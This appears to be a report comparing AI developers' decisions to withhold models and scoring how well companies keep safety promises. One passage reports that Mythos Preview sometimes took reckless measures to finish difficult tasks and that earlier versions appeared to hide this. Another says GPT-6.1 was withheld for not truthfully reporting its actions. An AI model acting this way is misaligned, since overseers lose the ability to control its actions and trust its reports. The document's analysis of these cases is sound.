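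AISI had no product to sell, and its result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable at hacking. The exercise didn't directly test Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model, since a model can work through a practice network without finding a previously unknown flaw in a major browser. It also had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, so it can't establish how the model would do against a well-defended company.

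Capability tests also could not establish that restricting the model was the best response. That depends on how quickly the partners could repair the flaws, how soon other developers would have similar models, and whether safeguards could have blocked attackers while letting ordinary customers use the model. The outside evidence makes the danger credible, but the view that restriction was the best response is Anthropic's judgement.

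Anthropic later released other models of the Mythos class, including Mythos 5.2 in November. It could still have been sincere about the April restriction, because it said then that it eventually wanted customers to be able to use such models safely, and a head start for defenders loses value over time. To judge whether Anthropic applied its reasoning consistently, readers can check what had changed by each later release, such as how many of the flaws had been repaired and how well the new safeguards resisted attack.

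### Binding rules or a commercial choice?

When a company withholds a model, some people take it as evidence that the company's safety rules work. Others suspect that the company made an ordinary business decision, or couldn't afford to run the model for millions of customers, and called this caution.

Anthropic ruled out the simplest version of the first reading when it wrote, in a footnote to the Mythos card, that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Participants in the forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* argued over this footnote. One took it to mean that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. Another, who claimed no expertise, called that too pessimistic, because Anthropic might only have meant that the danger was specific and didn't come from an intelligence that was too powerful in general.

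The commenter's reading fits the card better. In the card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. The policy's thresholds, as Anthropic summarised them in July, also didn't include hacking. But the critic has a point too. If the policy didn't require the restriction, Anthropic was free to make the opposite decision, so the episode is better evidence of its leaders' judgement in April 2026 than of the strength of its rules.

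OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have been discretionary. Jain spoke of a bar for alignment, not a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

The suspicion that developers withhold models as marketing has a long history. OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, when several of Anthropic's future founders, including Amodei, worked there. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi still considers that caution reasonable, because nobody knew what such a model would do, and sees the Mythos case as different because Anthropic could name the danger. Caution can also be good for business. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped in November on news of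 its latest delays, while criticism from AI safety advocates was growing.

The stated reason for withholding a model helps to separate the two readings. Warning that a model can break into almost anything also makes the product look good. Admitting that a model doesn't tell users truthfully what it did is unflattering, especially for a company about to sell the next version to the same customers. By this test, OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 is more believable than Anthropic's for withholding Mythos, although Anthropic published far more evidence.

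Another way to check a developer's safety explanation is to look at what it gave up. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference. That was a real sacrifice, though OpenAI had a replacement ready within two months. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview but kept its partners. How much it lost depends on whether it had enough chips to serve everyone, which isn't public.

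Neither reading fits Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth or Gemini 3.5 Pro, because their developers didn't claim to be cautious and the reported reasons are commercial. Those models belong in a record of missed release dates, but they aren't evidence about whether safety rules bind. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety results can stop a release at OpenAI. Mythos Preview is good evidence that Anthropic will limit a release when it sees a specific danger, even when no rule requires it to.

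### Use inside the company

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Anthropic staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Signs during training that the model would be very capable had worried the company, so before giving staff access it held a 24-hour alignment review to make sure the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic says it had never held such a review before.

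After the review, Anthropic used the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, because it was so reliable, according to a company passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. In rare cases the model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes appeared to hide that they had done so. The average risk per task may have fallen while the total risk rose, because staff gave the model more tasks and watched each one less closely. Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic chose to publish a system card.

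Much less is public about the others. Meta said it used the unreleased Behemoth as a "teacher" for the smaller Llama 4 models, which anyone could download, by training them to imitate its output. If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus in a similar way. Models trained this way can inherit the teacher's flaws, which is a good reason to want safety results for the teacher too. Google hasn't said whether its staff use Gemini 3.5 Pro.

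OpenAI hasn't said whether its employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai reports that Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use may be lower. thezvi quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording doesn't rule out an internal model having reached the threshold earlier.

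Scripps News reported that Anthropic is holding back the general release of new advanced models. For any such model, the most useful questions for the company are when its own staff began using it and whether it will publish a card before customers get access. Anthropic answered both questions for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on internal deployment, so both companies know how to report on internal use.

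## Scoring a developer's record across many promises

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, but it also dissolved a team it had promised computing power to. Neither case alone shows how far to trust the company's next promise, so several groups have scored developers on many promises or practices. These scores may measure what a company disclosed, whether it kept its promises, or how safe its models are, and a reader needs to know which before using one.

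### The White House and Seoul commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had accepted the White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company earned a point for a question only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately answered the 30 questions for each company, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

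Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The study measures only fulfilment that companies have documented in public, so a company that guards its model weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps for good reason, gets no credit. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

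Some points were also too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The average score for this commitment was 92% across all the companies, but 84% among the eight that made such models.

Eight companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims in them. For example, Meta counted its public documentation as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

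The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed table.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments on whether they had adopted adequate safety frameworks by the 10 February 2025 deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six of the 16 got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The announcement of the grades quoted no replies from the companies.

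These grades measure more directly whether companies kept their promises, because the companies had promised to publish something. But the grades also depend on what counts as adequate. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes frameworks from ten of the 16 companies, so the six F grades probably went to the companies that had published nothing. Meta and xAI were on METR's list, xAI with only a draft, but the Midas Project still judged that both fell short. It counted six successes, whereas counting every company that had published a document would give ten.

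### Scoring the frameworks themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that adopted its competitors' best rule on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by using rules that already exist.

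These scores measure how strong the written promises are, not whether companies keep them. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider", even if the company later does nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite xAI, which had promised to share test results but launched Grok 4 without a model card. xAI published the card later, so "late" describes the outcome better than "broken". Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

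A framework's score also goes out of date when the company revises the document. Stelling and colleagues scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers and found 392 significant changes in the eight revisions for which the developer had published an explanation. For 252 of these changes (64%), a reader of the explanation alone would not learn which commitment had changed and in which direction, though in about half of those cases the explanation named the general subject. OpenAI's April 2025 change log, for example, had 12 items for 42 significant changes. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

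Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%.

Zhu's figures are approximate. Claude models did much of the initial classification and all of the repeat checks, and no other person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, and the share of unexplained changes came out at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The differences were mostly over whether an explanation was complete or partial.

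Zhu measured whether companies disclosed changes to their rules, not whether they followed the rules. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 study of compliance across the industry. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that such assessments were rare because most frameworks were new, little information was public, and no standard outside audit existed.

### Two broader indices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and each chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

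Of these scores, the index comes closest to measuring actual safety, because it includes models' results on safety tests and companies' records of serious incidents. It also covers many other things, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey, but xAI, for the first time, did not.

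The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are true. The grades also predate the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the attack or the pauses that followed. The panel did consider that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their earlier pause pledges, which Axios covered under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

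*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only disclosure. It gives 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 40, significantly lower than the previous year, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to the same source, neither shared any information about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them.

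A company could score well on this index by describing a dangerous model candidly. Its score may depend more on who its customers are than on its attitude to safety. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open, especially about how they built their models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers had to compile reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. The models scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, are now old.

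### Why the rankings disagree

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: framework text | Future of Life Institute: safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on the White House commitments because of three questions that have little to do with dangerous models. They cover whether a company supports work on problems such as climate change, trains students and workers, and helps citizens understand the technology. OpenAI earned two points on these questions and Anthropic earned none. Without them, Anthropic would lead 89% to 85%.

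Weighting can also change the ranking. Google beats Microsoft by 77% to 73% when every question counts equally. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%, because it did better on two commitments with only two or three questions each.

Meta scores slightly higher than Google on the text of its framework, but the Future of Life Institute ranks Meta well behind Google. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta committed more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's panel also considered research, testing and incidents, where Google has a stronger record, so Google can have better practices despite its weaker written promises.

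xAI gets a similar score to several larger companies for its written framework, but an F for its practices. It has no score at all on the White House commitments because it never made those promises. That is neither a success nor a failure, although a reader who looked only at broken promises might think better of xAI than of the companies that signed.

### A method for scoring promises

Anyone can score a company's record with a spreadsheet. The first step is to choose a rule for which promises to include, such as every safety promise in the company's announcements, frameworks and system cards during one year. Finishing the list before looking up the outcomes helps keep it from filling up with the best-known failures.

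The list should give each promise's exact wording and date, as in the comparison with a system card, plus any deadline and the evidence that would settle it. The scorer then marks each promise as kept, late, partly kept, broken, withdrawn, not yet due or uncheckable, and notes who supplied the evidence. A second person should mark the same list without seeing the first person's answers. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of their questions, even though the answers were yes or no and the documents were public.

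Suppose a company made ten promises. It kept four on time, was late with one and broke one. Outsiders can't check the other four. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate its score:

| Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kept out of 10 promises | 40% | How many of its promises can outsiders confirm that it kept on time? |
| 4 kept out of 6 checkable promises | 67% | When outsiders can tell, how often does it keep its promises on time? |
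| 4 kept, plus half credit for the late one, out of 6 | 75% | When outsiders can tell, how much does it deliver, with a penalty for lateness? |

The 40% figure is useful for judging how much the company has demonstrated. Only one promise is known to be broken, so the figure doesn't mean that the company broke the other 60%. If it kept all four uncheckable promises on time, its true on-time rate would be 80%.

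The 67% figure is a poor guide to whether the company will keep a vague promise, because nobody knows how its earlier vague promises turned out, and because a company may take more care when it knows outsiders can check. It is a better guide to new promises that are specific and have a date.

Half credit makes sense when a late result is still useful. A safety framework that arrives six months late can still guide later models, but a warning published after an attack may be worth very little. The one-half figure is arbitrary, and giving late results full credit would raise the score from 75% to 83%. It is fairest to report the counts as well as the percentage.

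With only six checkable promises, luck also affects the score. If they were a random sample of the company's promises, the 95% confidence interval around the 67% score would run from about 30% to 90%, so a rival that scored 80% on a similar number of promises would not have shown that it was more reliable.

How the scorer divides promises can matter just as much. Splitting one kept promise into four parts means the company has kept seven of nine checkable promises, or 78%. If the scorer instead splits the broken promise into four broken parts, the score falls to 44%. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document instead of by commitment, the share without a full explanation fell from 64% to 49%. The scorer should set the splitting rule before looking at the outcomes.

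A simple count also treats a late blog post and an unsafe training run as equal failures. Giving important promises more weight fixes this but adds another judgement, so it helps to publish the unweighted result too.

### Three biases

A company can protect its record by making vague promises. Suppose one company makes ten checkable promises and keeps eight, while another makes two checkable promises, keeps both, and adds eight statements such as "we take safety seriously". The second scores 100% on checkable promises and the first only 80%, although the first has given the public far more to rely on. Readers can see this difference if the score is reported alongside the share of promises that outsiders can check, which is 100% for the first company and 20% for the second.

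Companies that promise more have more chances to fail in public. A company that keeps 27 of 30 promises has three failures for critics to list, while one that keeps one of two has a single failure. Comparing the share of promises kept helps, but not when a company promises nothing. In that case, a scorer can list the promises rivals have made and mark which ones the company has declined to make. Companies that are open about their revisions face the same problem. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its seven policy revisions, which made it much easier for critics to find what it had weakened.

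People are more likely to investigate a famous company's promises. About half a dozen people told a journalist what happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge, but few reporters would look for similar sources at a less prominent company. A list of known broken promises will therefore overrepresent famous companies, even if others are just as unreliable. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this bias by asking the same 30 questions about every signatory. Where that would take too long, a scorer can investigate a random sample of each company's promises.

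### Outcomes of the main promises

All three biases affect the table below, a selection of well-known promises as of early December 2026, so calculating a score for each company from it would be a mistake. "Confidence" refers to the stated outcome. It is high when outsiders can see the outcome, medium when judging it requires some interpretation or partly relies on the company's account, and low when the evidence is mostly private.

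| Promise | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023: test Gemini rigorously before release | Tested; "rigorously" uncheckable | Medium |
| OpenAI, 2023: give 20% of secured computing power to superintelligence alignment | The named team got far less; company-wide total unknown | Medium for the team, low for the company |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if it can't follow its safety rules | Withdrawn in February 2026 | High |
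| OpenAI, May 2024: finish a safety review in 90 days | Finished; date of the report to the board unknown | Medium |
| OpenAI, May 2024: publish an update on the review | Kept | High |
| Meta, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Published; adequacy disputed | High for publication |
| xAI, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Late; only a draft by the deadline | High |
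| Anthropic, June 2024: release Claude 3.5 Opus that year | Broken | High |
| Google, 2023 and 2024: report on major models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published 22 days after release; breach disputed | High for the dates |
| Google, 2024: disclose any government role in testing, including for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not clearly kept | Medium |
| OpenAI, 2025: protect against misbehaviour by models with High cyber ability | Disputed for GPT-5.3-Codex | Low |
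| Google, May 2026: release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June | Broken | High |
| xAI, August 2026: release Grok 5 by the end of the year | Not yet due | High |
| OpenAI, August 2026: hold its largest planned RL run until it has more evidence of safety | Held until 28 August; sufficiency of the evidence uncheckable | Low |
| OpenAI, August 2026: have government agencies and outside groups test Astra | Partly kept | Medium |
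| OpenAI, September 2026: publish detailed safety results for Astra | Kept | High |
| OpenAI, September 2026: accept no loss of monitoring beyond a limit | Uncheckable; limit unpublished | High |
| Anthropic, September 2026: give embedded evaluators employee-like access | Largely kept for METR | Medium |
| OpenAI, September 2026: give embedded evaluators employee-like access | Not kept in the first phase | Medium |
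| White House accord signatories, 2026: hire an external auditor by 31 December | Not yet due | High |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before a new model helps build its successors | Uncheckable so far | High |
| Anthropic, November 2026: delay pre-training until January, or longer if necessary | Not yet due | High |
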